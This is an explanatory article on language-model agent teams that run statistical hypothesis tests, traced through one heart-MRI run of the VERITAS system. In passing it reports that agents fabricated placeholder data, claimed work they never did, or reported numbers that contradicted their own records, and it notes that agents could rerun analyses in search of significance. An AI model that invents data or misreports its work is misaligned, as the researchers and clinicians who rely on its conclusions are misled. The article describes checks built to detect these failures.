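# Automated hypothesis testing by teams of language-model agents

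## What it means to automate a hypothesis test from start to finish

A hypothesis test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether data give reason to reject the assumption that some effect is absent. The test comes near the end of a longer job. Someone first has to turn a hypothesis stated in ordinary language into groups to compare and a quantity to measure, get the measurements, and write the code. After running the test, they have to work out what the result means for the original hypothesis. Since about 2024, researchers have built systems in which language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) do all of this, often with several models working under different instructions. A person supplies a hypothesis and a dataset and gets back a conclusion and a folder of files.

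The folder matters because usually nobody watched the work. A reader who doubts a human analyst's report can question the analyst. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers of an automated system's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. How much they could check afterwards depends on which files the system saved and whether the mistake they are looking for would show in them.

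### One question, four specialists

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system of the same name that tests hypotheses on heart and brain scans. It gives the example of a neuro-oncologist with a question about glioblastoma, the most aggressive of the common gliomas, a family of brain tumours. The neuro-oncologist wants to know whether glioblastomas also have a larger contrast-enhancing part than lower-grade gliomas. This part is the tissue that turns bright on an MRI scan after an injection of contrast dye.

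The clinician first has to specify which patients to include. Under the World Health Organization's classification, grade 4 tumours with a mutation in the IDH genes have not counted as glioblastoma since 2021. "Grade 4" and "glioblastoma" therefore refer to different groups of patients, and a list that follows the older rules will mix glioblastomas with these IDH-mutant tumours.

An imaging specialist then marks the tumour on every scan, by hand or with software, to produce a segmentation mask, a map of which points in the image belong to a given structure. A clinician who asks for "tumour size" and means only the bright part can easily get a measurement of the whole tumour and the surrounding swelling.

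The programmer counts the marked points, multiplies by the volume that each point represents, and joins the volumes to the patient table. If the programmer matches rows by order instead of by patient number, one missing scan assigns every later volume to the wrong patient. The statistician receives a table with columns for group and volume. If the segmentation failed in eleven patients and the programmer dropped them, the table doesn't show it. The statistician's "no significant difference" may become "no difference" by the time it reaches the clinician.

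Errors this simple have got into prominent papers. *Five selfish reasons to work reproducibly* describes how Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two biostatisticians at M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, examined a series of high-impact papers by breast cancer researchers at Duke University. They found inconsistent patient numbers, swapped labels, and samples that appeared several times in one dataset with conflicting annotations. Any co-author could have spotted these errors on a laptop, but because the data and analysis were not transparent, untangling them took what Baggerly and Coombes called forensic bioinformatics. An automated system can make the same mistakes at each handover, from the choice of patients to the mask, the table and the test.

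### The statistics, with one example

Suppose the neuro-oncologist has scans of 20 patients with glioblastoma and 20 with lower-grade gliomas. The enhancing tumour averages 30 millilitres in the first group and 22 in the second. The standard deviation, which is how far a patient's tumour volume typically is from the group's average, is 12 millilitres in both groups.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the two kinds of tumour have the same average volume in the wider population of patients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed 8 millilitres, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, so this result is narrowly significant. A common mistake is to read p = 0.04 as a 4% probability that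 the null hypothesis is true.

An effect size measures how big the difference is. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 8 / 12 = 0.67. The 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true difference, here from 0.3 to 15.7 millilitres. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval only just excludes zero, which agrees with the p-value, and it is about as compatible with a trivial difference as with a very large one.

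A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5% of tests of true null hypotheses. Power is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists, and it depends heavily on the number of patients. In the table, only the group size varies, while the averages and standard deviation are the same as in the example. The last column gives the power to detect a true effect of d = 0.5.

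| Patients per group | Observed d | 95% interval (ml) | p-value | Power for a true d of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | −3.3 to 19.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.3 to 15.7 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 64 | 0.67 | 3.8 to 12.2 | below 0.001 | 0.80 |

With ten patients per group, the same difference is no longer significant. A study of that size would miss a medium-sized effect about four times in five, so the result in that row doesn't show that the tumours are equally large.

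Automation makes false positives a more pressing problem because a program can so easily run another test. If it makes 20 independent comparisons where no effect exists and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, there is a 64% chance that this p-value is under 0.05. Statistical tools for testing in many rounds, such as e-values, help only if the system counts every test it ran.

### Agents and the files they leave

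A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, where it calls a tool or runs code, reads the result, and then decides what to do next. A tool call is a structured request the model writes, such as the name of a segmentation program with a list of patients and the structure to mark. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the output to the model as text. When an agent writes code, the code usually runs in a sandbox, an environment that isolates it from the rest of the computer and often stops it after a set time. The sandbox limits the damage bad code can do to other files, but it doesn't catch errors in the analysis, such as a script that compares the wrong patients.

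An agent team is a group of agents that share one task but have different instructions, and sometimes different underlying models. Developers may divide the roles as a human team would, with one agent acting as the statistician and another as the imaging specialist. They also commonly split the work into phases, each of which must produce an output that the next phase uses. For example, the planning phase must produce a plan file before any measurement starts.

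Every file that a run saves is an artifact. For the tumour question, the artifacts would include the analysis plan (the structured file that fixes groups, measurements, test and covariates before the analysis), the masks, the script, the results file and the written conclusion. A team of agents may leave a more complete record than a team of people. A radiologist and a statistician can agree on the meaning of "tumour size" in conversation and never write it down, whereas agents exchange text and files, all of which the system can keep.

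### Proposing, testing and writing

Writers on "AI scientists" often fail to distinguish several kinds of work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review, and compares seven systems that automate different combinations of these. The first version of The AI Scientist, a 2024 system for computer science, automates all four. Robin, a 2025 biomedical system, proposes candidate treatments by itself but leaves the laboratory experiments to human researchers and writes no papers.

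Automated hypothesis testing, in the strict sense, covers only testing a hypothesis that the system is given and must test as stated. The aim is to find out what a particular dataset shows about that hypothesis, and an expert can often check the system's answer by working it out independently from the same data. Proposing a hypothesis and writing a paper have broader aims and call for different standards. A proposed hypothesis should be new and plausible, and it may take years to learn whether it was any good. A paper has to present and defend a whole piece of research.

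Generating and testing hypotheses are not always separate steps. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, which investigates questions that a scientist defines but also generates hypotheses along the way. This is legitimate exploration, but it becomes a problem when an agent adjusts a hypothesis to fit the data and then tests the new version on the same data, because the p-value is calculated as if the data had no part in choosing the hypothesis.

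### From Adam to the agents of 2026

Programs have taken part in scientific reasoning since the 1960s, when DENDRAL worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometry data. Most of its successors neither designed nor ran their own experiments, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). The same group's Robot Scientist, Adam, did both. It combined robot arms and incubators with a logical model of yeast metabolism to look for the unidentified genes behind 13 yeast enzymes. Adam formed 20 hypotheses, tested them all by growing yeast strains that each lacked one gene, and confirmed 12. *Science* published the work as *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam's hypotheses had to fit a rigid logical form that linked a gene's code to an enzyme's number, a restriction that language models removed. In 2024, The AI Scientist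 went from idea to manuscript using fixed code templates, which its second version dropped in 2025. Luo and colleagues report that papers from such systems, with varying amounts of human help, also passed peer review in 2025 at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICLR and at the main ACL conference on language processing. The systems of 2026 include several for clinical and brain data.

As of late 2026, agents are fast and often competent at specified analyses, but much weaker at open-ended research. In October, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reported that 1,946 agents took 32 minutes to turn existing mouse-brain results into leads for laboratory tests. Also in October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine frontier agents write follow-up papers on 15 open problems set by scientists. None of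 the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

The figure of 114 is somewhat uncertain because the judge was a language model. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions, twice as many passed. The tasks were also broader than a test of one stated hypothesis. Still, the most common failures were mismatches between a report and the files behind it, and a narrower task does not remove that problem.

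### Audit trail, reproducibility, correctness

A raw log is a chronological record of what a program did. Every computation has one in principle, as the statistician Roger Peng remarks in a passage quoted in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). An agent's log may contain thousands of lines, with failed scripts, abandoned ideas and several versions of the same result, and it may not show which version went into the report. An audit trail is a set of linked artifacts that lets someone trace a conclusion back to the plan. A reader could trace "8 millilitres" to a line in a results file, then to the version of the script that wrote the line, the masks, the list of patients and finally the plan.

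Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist somewhere in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searches the outputs for the reported value accepts 87–95% of these misattributed numbers, so a reliable check needs a link from each number to the output it came from. Some research groups now have the agents record these links during the work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents of 35 laboratories kept a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

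The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and reserve "replicability" for consistent results from new data. For clinical research, *Pragmatic reproducible research* (Rasmussen, Whitley and Welty, 2023) defines reproducibility as being able to generate the same estimates, confidence intervals and p-values again from the raw data. An analysis can be reproducible without leaving much of a trail. The tumour script may return p = 0.04 every time even though no file records why eleven patients are missing. Rerunning the saved script will normally give the same number, but agents given the same sentence a second time may well write a different script.

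An analysis is correct if it answers the question. Keeping a good record of the work and getting the same result on a rerun don't guarantee this. An undetected error in the code produces the same wrong result each time. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, add problems outside the code: confounding (a third factor that produces the apparent effect), poor study design, and missing data.

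Adam, for example, hypothesized that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. It ran growth assays with 11 nutrients that should affect a strain without this enzyme, saw the predicted pattern, and counted the hypothesis as confirmed. The records were very thorough, with a formal description of Adam's research that had over 10,000 units, nested ten levels deep, and was linked to 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. Repeating the analysis on the same growth curves should give the same answer today. But YIL033C encodes part of a protein kinase that helps to regulate metabolism, which could also explain the growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast could not represent control by kinases, so Adam never considered this alternative. Sparkes and colleagues class the conclusion as incorrect, though they leave open the possibility that the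 protein does both jobs. Even if it does, the growth data could not establish that YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, and a reader would have needed knowledge of yeast from outside the records to notice this.

Knowing about an error may not be enough either. The investigators in the Duke case knew of numerous statistical and coding errors but regarded them as "differences of opinion". *Reproducible Research* (2020) therefore concludes that compulsory code sharing would have made little difference. One response is to build the search for alternatives into the system. Poldrack (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, argues that an analytic output becomes a defensible claim only after someone has weighed the alternatives and limited the claim to what the evidence supports. Poldrack describes Brain Researcher, a neuroimaging system with rules for which analyses agents may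 run, which checks they must perform and how much they may claim. In benchmarks across seven models, it raised how often agents picked the right tool first from 23.3% to 93.6%. Verifiable grounding, meaning results with support that someone can check, rose from 4.6% to 22.0%.

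## One heart-scan hypothesis from sentence to verdict

The best documented run of VERITAS starts from the sentence "DCM patients show significantly lower LVEF than normal controls". Stoffl and colleagues published the system at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026, and the supplement to their paper reproduces the run's plan, part of its code and its results. The run is a good one to follow because a cardiologist could predict the outcome without looking at the scans, so anything odd along the way probably comes from the system and not from the patients.

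### The disease, the measurement and the scans

Dilated cardiomyopathy (DCM) is a disease in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, becomes enlarged and contracts weakly. *Dilated cardiomyopathy evaluation with Imagenomics* gives the European Society of Cardiology's definition, which excludes cases where another condition, such as high blood pressure, valve disease or coronary artery disease, explains these changes.

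LVEF is the left ventricular ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the ventricle that one heartbeat pumps out. Calculating it takes two volumes. The end-diastolic volume (EDV) is the volume when the ventricle is fullest, and the end-systolic volume (ESV) is what remains after it has contracted:

LVEF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV × 100

A ventricle that holds 150 millilitres when full and 60 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60%. One that has stretched to 250 millilitres and still holds 200 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 20%. According to *Risk stratification in early non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy*, the current definition of weak contraction is an ejection fraction below 50%, and MRI is the standard method for measuring the size of the ventricle.

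The scans come from ACDC, a public collection of heart MRI from the University Hospital of Dijon. CREATIS's *Database access*, a page from the Lyon laboratory that hosts the data, lists 150 patients in five groups of 30: dilated cardiomyopathy, normal hearts (NOR in the files), thickened heart muscle, previous heart attack and abnormal right ventricle. Each scan is a short film of the beating heart in parallel slices 5 or 10 millimetres apart. The dataset gives each patient's height and weight, and the moments in the film when the heart is fullest and most contracted. It doesn't give age or sex, so no analysis of ACDC can adjust for them.

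### Who does what

VERITAS has three agents that plan and interpret: a principal investigator, a medical imaging specialist and a statistician. A fourth agent, the critic, looks for faults while the others write and run code. Each role consists mostly of instructions that give the agent a title, a field of expertise, a goal and a description of its duties. Some agents also get tools. The imaging specialist, for instance, has one tool that counts the patients in a group and another that lists the structures the segmentation software can find.

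Stoffl and colleagues tested two teams with the same instructions but different underlying models:

| Work | Local team | Frontier team |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator and imaging specialist | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.2 |
| Statistician in discussions, and critic | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 Mini |
| Writing code | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5.2 |

The local models' names include their size in billions of parameters. Anyone can download these models, and the local team ran on single graphics cards, so a hospital could use it without sending patient data to an outside company. The run described here used the frontier team, which used OpenAI's models over the internet. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025.

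In both teams, one model chooses the statistical test in discussion and a different model writes the code for it. The coding model receives the others' decisions mainly through the plan, so anything the plan leaves out is open to interpretation.

### Planning

The planning phase allows up to three rounds of discussion. In this run, the principal investigator specified the ejection fraction as the quantity to measure, wrote out its formula, and ruled out any substitute. It also recommended comparing the two groups without adjusting for other variables. The imaging specialist used its tools to confirm that "left heart ventricle" was an available structure and that each group had 30 patients. The statistician proposed Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups have the same spread.

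The statistician must also calculate power before the analysis. With 30 patients per group, the power to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) is 0.48, well below the usual target of 0.80, so the statistician flagged the study as underpowered for an effect of that size. The warning doesn't stop a run, and it affects the verdict only if the result is not significant.

At the end of the discussion, the principal investigator writes the plan in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The plan for this run specifies the two groups, the left ventricle, the two moments in the heartbeat (ED and ES), the measurement and the test. It also contains the power calculation and a feasibility field, set to TESTABLE.

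The feasibility field can end a run. If the dataset lacks something the hypothesis requires, the agents enter UNTESTABLE with a list of what is missing, and the system stops and classifies the hypothesis as invalid. Another hypothesis that Stoffl and colleagues wrote for ACDC is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have higher blood pressure than normal controls. The dataset contains no blood pressures, so the agents should stop. To continue, they would have to find a substitute or make up the numbers.

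Next, an ordinary program with no language model checks that the plan has all the required fields and that its groups, moments and patient variables exist in the dataset. The program can't check whether the plan fits the hypothesis. A plan that compared the wrong groups, such as dilated cardiomyopathy and thickened heart muscle, would pass because ACDC has both. A person can check the fit in a minute by reading the sentence and the plan side by side. The formula takes slightly longer to check, because the plan gives the measurement only as "LVEF" and the reader has to find the definition in the discussion transcript or the script.

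### Segmentation

Measuring the volumes requires a segmentation mask of the left ventricle at both moments for every patient. The agents write a short script that produces a request file listing each scan by dataset, patient and moment, along with the structure to mark. With 60 patients and two moments each, the file has 120 entries.

The request goes to a separate model called SAT, short for Segment Anything with Text. SAT takes the name of a structure as input, whereas traditional segmentation models learn a fixed set of structures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained it on more than 22,000 scans from 72 datasets, covering 497 kinds of structures and lesions (*Large-Vocabulary Segmentation for Medical Images with Text Prompts*, 2023).

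SAT first converts the words "left heart ventricle" into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Zhao and colleagues trained this step on anatomical definitions and marked scans. A second part of the model computes a vector for every point in the scan. Because hearts differ, a third part adjusts the words' vector to fit the scan. SAT then multiplies the adjusted vector by each point's vector and converts the result into a probability that the point belongs to the ventricle. The points with a high enough probability form the mask.

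VERITAS uses SAT-Nano, the smaller of two versions, which has 110 million parameters. On ACDC scans held back from training, SAT-Nano reached an average Dice score of 85.5, compared with 90.8 for a model trained only on ACDC. The Dice score is twice the overlap between two masks divided by the sum of their sizes, on a scale where 100 means the masks are identical.

SAT had an advantage in this hypothesis test that it wouldn't have in a new hospital. Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 80% of each of 72 datasets, including ACDC. Its training data therefore probably included many of the 120 scans in the run, along with their correct masks.

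Errors in the second mask matter most for weakly contracting hearts, and this hypothesis is about patients with such hearts. The enlarged ventricle from earlier holds 250 millilitres when full and 200 after contracting. If the second mask is 10% too small, the measured volume after contraction falls to 180 millilitres and the ejection fraction rises from 20% to 28%. In the normal ventricle, the same error changes 60 millilitres to 54 and raises the ejection fraction only from 60% to 64%. Errors of this size couldn't hide a difference of 40 percentage points between groups, but they could easily create or hide a difference of five.

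The agents won't detect such errors. In ordinary use there is no correct mask to compare with, so Stoffl and colleagues instruct the imaging specialist to "assume segmentations are adequate for analysis". The specialist may discuss technical problems such as blurring from movement, but it may not treat missing quality scores as a reason for an inconclusive verdict. This keeps the agents from rejecting every study for lack of information they can never have, but a positive verdict doesn't show that the masks are accurate. To check them, a person has to lay the saved masks over the scans, as Stoffl and colleagues do for one patient from each group.

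### Why the agents can't open the files themselves

After segmentation, Stoffl and colleagues require the agent to use a small set of functions rather than letting it search the computer for files and load whatever looks useful. These functions list the patients, return a patient's group and other details, show which scan belongs to which moment, load the mask of a named structure, and calculate a volume from a mask.

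This interface makes the script easier to check. If all measurements must come through the mask-loading function, a reader or a program can search the script for numbers that come from anywhere else. The interface also prevents some errors. The script in this run requests each mask by patient number and moment, so it can't assign volumes to the wrong patients by matching rows in the wrong order. The volume function already accounts for the size of each point, which an agent might otherwise get wrong.

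The agents can still combine the volumes in any formula, and the interface won't stop a script that selects the wrong group or subtracts the volumes in the wrong order. The restriction also seems to depend partly on rules and checks. The coding agent's instructions forbid searching the file system as a substitute for the interface, which would be unnecessary if such a search were impossible.

### Statistics and the critic

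The coding agent then writes a Python script that loads both masks for each patient in the two groups and calculates the ejection fraction. Before the test, the script checks that both volumes are finite, that the full ventricle's volume is above zero, that the contracted ventricle's volume isn't negative, and that it isn't larger than the full ventricle's. The last check would catch a swap of the two moments, since nearly every patient would fail it.

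These checks miss errors in slice spacing. If the file gave the spacing as 5 millimetres when the slices were 10 millimetres apart, both volumes would come out at half their true size. The ejection fraction wouldn't change, because the factor of two cancels in the formula. The result for this hypothesis would still be right, but a later study that reused the volumes to compare heart sizes would be wrong.

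The agent runs the script in a sandbox and can revise it, with up to eight executions in a round and a time limit of 20 minutes. For the heart hypotheses, the frontier team averaged 4.9 executions in this phase, partly because it kept adding plots and checks of its assumptions.

Repeated execution is necessary for fixing code, but an agent that has seen p = 0.07 could also use it to try another test or remove a few patients. Stoffl and colleagues limit this risk by fixing the groups and the test in the plan and by giving the critic a list of faults that it must treat as blocking:

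- The script uses invented data. An agent that can't load the masks may fill in placeholder numbers so that the rest of its code runs. This happens in practice: the system's checks caught invented data in 8.8% of the local team's runs that reached the statistics phase.
- The script takes its main data from outside the interface.
- The script drops patients, for example by analysing only the first ten in each group to save time.
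- The results file is missing or lacks required fields.
- The script departs from the planned groups, test or adjustments without giving a reason.
- The plan requires an adjustment for another variable and the script doesn't make it.

The agents may still change the test if the data violate its assumptions, provided they choose a valid alternative and record the reason. Without this exception, they would sometimes have to run a test already found to be unsuitable. But the exception leaves room for judgement by a language model, which is GPT-5 Mini in the frontier team. Removing the critic from the local team made little difference to the team's accuracy.

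### Interpretation

In the last phase, the agents discuss the results without running any new analysis. Under their instructions, a YES verdict requires a p-value below 0.05 and a difference in the hypothesized direction. INCONCLUSIVE is allowed only if the result isn't significant and the planning phase found too little power. Other valid results get a NO. The agents have to determine the direction from the group averages rather than the sign of the effect size, because the sign depends on which group the script subtracts from the other.

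Separately, the evaluation software applies a fixed rule to the saved statistics to compute an evidence label. The agents don't see this label, so they can't copy it. A reader can then compare it with the agents' verdicts to find any that the statistics don't justify.

The agents' verdict file also has a field called "evidence_label", which the agents fill in themselves. A reader who opens only this file might mistake the agents' opinion for the output of the fixed rule. In the heart run the distinction made no difference, because the agents unanimously chose YES and entered SUPPORTED, which is also the correct label for this hypothesis.

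### Recalculating the result

The average ejection fraction was 18.6% (standard deviation 8.2) in the patients with dilated cardiomyopathy and 61.2% (standard deviation 5.3) in the normal controls. Each group had 30 patients, so the script's checks hadn't excluded anyone. The reported p-value was 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹.

With these averages, standard deviations and group sizes, a reader can recalculate most of the other results by hand. The difference between the averages is 18.6 − 61.2 = −42.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one sample of patients to another, is

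√(8.2² / 30 + 5.3² / 30) = 1.78

The t-statistic is the difference divided by the standard error, or −42.6 / 1.78 = −23.90 if the standard error isn't rounded first. For Cohen's d, the denominator is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

√((8.2² + 5.3²) / 2) = 6.90

This gives d = −42.6 / 6.90 = −6.17.

| Quantity | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (percentage points) | −42.6 | −42.6 |
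| t-statistic | −23.83 | −23.90 |
| Degrees of freedom | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Cohen's d | −6.15 | −6.17 |
| 95% confidence interval | −46.1 to −39.1 | −46.2 to −39.0 |

The small discrepancies in t and d come from rounding. A reported standard deviation of 8.2 could be anything from 8.15 to 8.25, and across the possible values t ranges from about −23.7 to −24.1. The two statistics are also consistent with each other, since with two groups of 30, d should be t multiplied by √(2/30), and −23.83 × 0.258 is −6.15.

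The reported confidence interval is slightly narrower than Welch's test gives, and rounding doesn't explain why. With 49.6 degrees of freedom, the interval should extend 2.009 standard errors, or about 3.6 points, to each side of the difference. The reported interval extends only 3.5 points, which matches a multiplier of 1.96, the value for very large samples. The script may have used 1.96, or it may have estimated the interval another way, such as by resampling the patients. The part of the code that Stoffl and colleagues print doesn't include this step, but the saved script would show which method was used. The discrepancy here is a tenth of a point at each end and doesn't affect the result. With ten patients per group, using 1.96 would make the interval about 7% too narrow.

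After a run, the evaluation software checks that the p-value lies between 0 and 1, that the effect size is a finite number with the same sign as the difference between the averages, and that the verdict agrees with the statistics. It also checks whether the executed analysis matches the plan. Another check requires the confidence interval to contain the effect size. This run would fail that check if the numbers were compared directly, even though nothing is wrong with the result, because the effect size (−6.15) is in standard deviations and the interval (−46.1 to −39.1) is in percentage points. A program can compare the two correctly only if the results file records which quantity the interval belongs to.

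The recalculation also depended on numbers that another run might not save. The template for the results file requires the p-value, the effect size and the sample sizes, but not the averages, the standard deviations or the interval. A reader with only the required fields could check whether d is consistent with p, but little else.

The recalculation can't show whether the masks are correct. If SAT had marked the wrong chamber in all 120 scans, the averages would be wrong, but t and d would still follow from them.

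### What each file is good for

To examine the steps before the statistics, a reader needs the other files. The artifacts in the following table all come from Stoffl and colleagues' list except the masks, which the system keeps in a database.

| Phase | Artifact | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Discussion transcript | Why did the agents choose this measurement and this test? |
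| Planning | Analysis plan | Do the groups, the structure and the test fit the hypothesis? |
| Planning | Power calculation | How large an effect could this number of patients reveal? |
| Segmentation | Request file | Which patients, moments and structures did the agents request? |
| Segmentation | SAT log | Which scans did SAT actually process? |
| Segmentation | Masks | Does the marked area match the ventricle on the scan? |
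| Statistics | Python script | How did the agent get from the masks to the p-value, and does a rerun give the same numbers? |
| Statistics | Results file | Do the reported statistics agree with each other? |
| Statistics | Plots | Are there outliers or impossible values? |
| Statistics | Execution logs | How often did the agent run its code, and what went wrong? |
| Interpretation | Discussion transcript | Did the agents base their verdict on the saved results? |
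| Interpretation | Verdict file | What did the agents conclude? |

Some of these files help a reader decide where to look in the others. In the group with dilated cardiomyopathy, an ejection fraction two standard deviations below the average would be about 2%, which is implausibly low even for a failing heart. The values may not be spread symmetrically, so perhaps no patient came close to that. The boxplot would show the lowest values, and a reader could open those patients' masks first, which is much quicker than inspecting all 120.

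### A hypothesis that was true in advance

The effect is enormous mainly because of how patients were selected, which none of these files records. According to CREATIS, patients entered the dilated cardiomyopathy group of ACDC only if their ejection fraction was below 40%. The hypothesis that this group has a lower ejection fraction than people with normal hearts was therefore practically certain to be true before VERITAS measured anything. CREATIS's *Classification rules* also state that patients with borderline values should not be placed in a particular group, which widens the gap. The difference would be smaller in an ordinary clinic, where some cases are mild or doubtful.

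Stoffl and colleagues use the hypothesis as a positive control, a case with a known answer that a working system should get right. The circularity does no harm for that purpose. The run is good evidence that VERITAS can select the right patients, obtain usable masks, apply the formula and run a suitable test. It provides no new evidence about the disease, because the very small p-value (7.33 × 10⁻²⁹) mostly reflects how the makers of the dataset chose the patients.

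A clinician might spot this at once, since weak contraction is part of the definition of the disease. With a less familiar disease or a private dataset, the reader would have to find out the criteria for assigning patients to each group. The plan for this run identifies the groups only by the labels "DCM" and "NOR". A field for these criteria would have made the problem visible, and the agents could have filled it in if their instructions had included the dataset's description.

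### The same sentence, 100 times

To see how much the outcome varies, Stoffl and colleagues gave the hypothesis to the local team 100 times. The median run took 3.6 minutes. Ninety-five runs succeeded, all with the verdict YES. The paper is unclear about the other five. Its table lists them as unsuccessful, while the text describes five runs labeled "underpowered".

The median p-value was 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ and the median effect size −6.15, the same as in the frontier team's run. This agreement between different language models is not very surprising, because two scripts that apply the same formula and the same test to the same masks have to give the same answer.

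The variation comes from the choice of test. In at least a quarter of the successful runs, the p-value was 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ or higher, about 10¹⁷ times the median. Stoffl and colleagues' own table therefore contradicts their statement that the p-values are tightly concentrated below 10⁻²⁸. The runs with these higher p-values probably used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the patients and ignores how far apart their values are. If all 30 patients in one group rank below all 30 in the other, the usual approximation for this test gives p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹. The corresponding effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, is then −1.00, which also appears in the table.

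Both tests are reasonable here, and the benchmark's own reference analysis uses Mann–Whitney. With groups this far apart, the choice can't affect the verdict. With a weaker effect, one test might give p = 0.04 and the other p = 0.06, and the verdict would depend on which one the statistician happened to propose. The files from a single run record that choice and often the reasons for it, but finding out how often the same team would have chosen differently takes repeated runs.

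## A fixed rule for calling a hypothesis supported, refuted or underpowered

A p-value above 0.05 is harder to interpret than the tiny one in the heart run. The effect may be absent or too small to matter, or the study may have had too few patients to detect it. We can't tell which from the p-value alone, and agents who discuss it may settle on whichever explanation sounds more convincing. Stoffl and colleagues therefore use a fixed rule, outside the agents' control, to compute the evidence label.

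### Two meanings of "not significant"

One of the brain-tumour hypotheses concerns 99 patients with lower-grade gliomas. In 13 of them, the tumour has lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19, a change called 1p/19q codeletion. The hypothesis is that contrast-enhancing tissue makes up a smaller share of these 13 tumours than of the other 86. With groups of these sizes, a t-test gives a significant result only if the observed difference is larger than about 0.59 standard deviations. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, about 62% of such studies would miss it, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

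Another hypothesis is that among patients with grade 4 gliomas, men are older than women. The dataset has 239 such men and 157 such women, enough for a more than 99% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A non-significant result is therefore good evidence against a difference that large.

A benchmark that accepts "no" as the right answer for both refuted and underpowered hypotheses rewards systems that always answer no. It also rewards bad code, since a script that garbles the measurements will often find no effect. Stoffl and colleagues publish a list of individual hypotheses, 59 of which are testable. The correct label is "supported" for 34 of these, "refuted" for 20 and "underpowered" for 5. A system that always answered "refuted" would be right in 34% of cases, or 42% if the benchmark merged "refuted" and "underpowered". With those labels merged, it would be right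 nearly every time on a benchmark made up mostly of small subgroups.

Merging the labels raised VERITAS's measured accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for the local team and 1.7 for the frontier team. The gain is small because few hypotheses are underpowered.

### The rule

The rule uses the p-value, the direction of the effect, and the test's power to detect the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

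| Evidence label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p < 0.05 and the effect is in the hypothesized direction |
| Refuted | p < 0.05 and the effect is in the opposite direction, or p ≥ 0.05 and power is at least 0.80 |
| Underpowered | p ≥ 0.05 and power is below 0.80 |
| Invalid | The dataset can't answer the question, or the run failed |

Power matters only when the result isn't significant. For example, Stoffl and colleagues included the hypothesis that patients with grade 4 tumours live longer if the tumour has an IDH mutation. They intended it as an underpowered case, because only 28 of the 395 patients have the mutation. But the difference in survival was significant, so the correct label is "supported".

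This is reasonable, although significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect. With ten patients per group, an observed difference has to reach 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction therefore overestimates it by about 88% or more.

The order of the conditions also casts doubt on Stoffl and colleagues' explanation that the five repeated heart runs were labeled "underpowered" because of minor differences in estimated power. Under their rule, power can't change the label of a significant result, so either those five runs didn't produce a significant p-value or the software doesn't apply the rule exactly as published.

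Two of the labels each cover two different situations. "Refuted" can mean strong evidence for the opposite effect or a failure to find the hypothesized one, and a reader has to check the p-value to tell which. "Invalid" can mean that the dataset lacks necessary data, such as blood pressures, or that the code crashed, which a reader can tell apart by checking the plan's feasibility field.

### Calculating power

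For a comparison of two groups, the evaluation software starts from the group sizes n₁ and n₂ and the smallest effect of interest d₀, in standard deviations. It calculates

λ = d₀ × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

This is roughly the t-statistic that a study would get, on average, if the true effect were d₀. Actual studies would get values scattered around λ, following what statisticians call a noncentral t-distribution. Power is the share of these values that lie beyond the threshold for significance:

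power = P(|T| > t*)

T is the t-statistic and t* is the threshold, which depends on the number of patients and is about 2 in all the examples below.

With 30 patients in each group, the square root is √15 = 3.87. For d₀ = 0.5, λ is 1.94, just below the threshold of 2.00, so slightly fewer than half of studies would be significant (the exact power is 0.48). For d₀ = 0.8, λ is 3.10 and the power is 0.86.

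For the 13 and 86 patients in the codeletion comparison, the square root is 3.36. With d₀ = 0.5, this gives λ = 1.68 and a power of 0.38. The small group limits the power, which would be 0.69 if the 99 patients were split as evenly as possible.

Other kinds of analysis need other formulas. For a correlation with a smallest value of interest r₀ in n patients, the software uses

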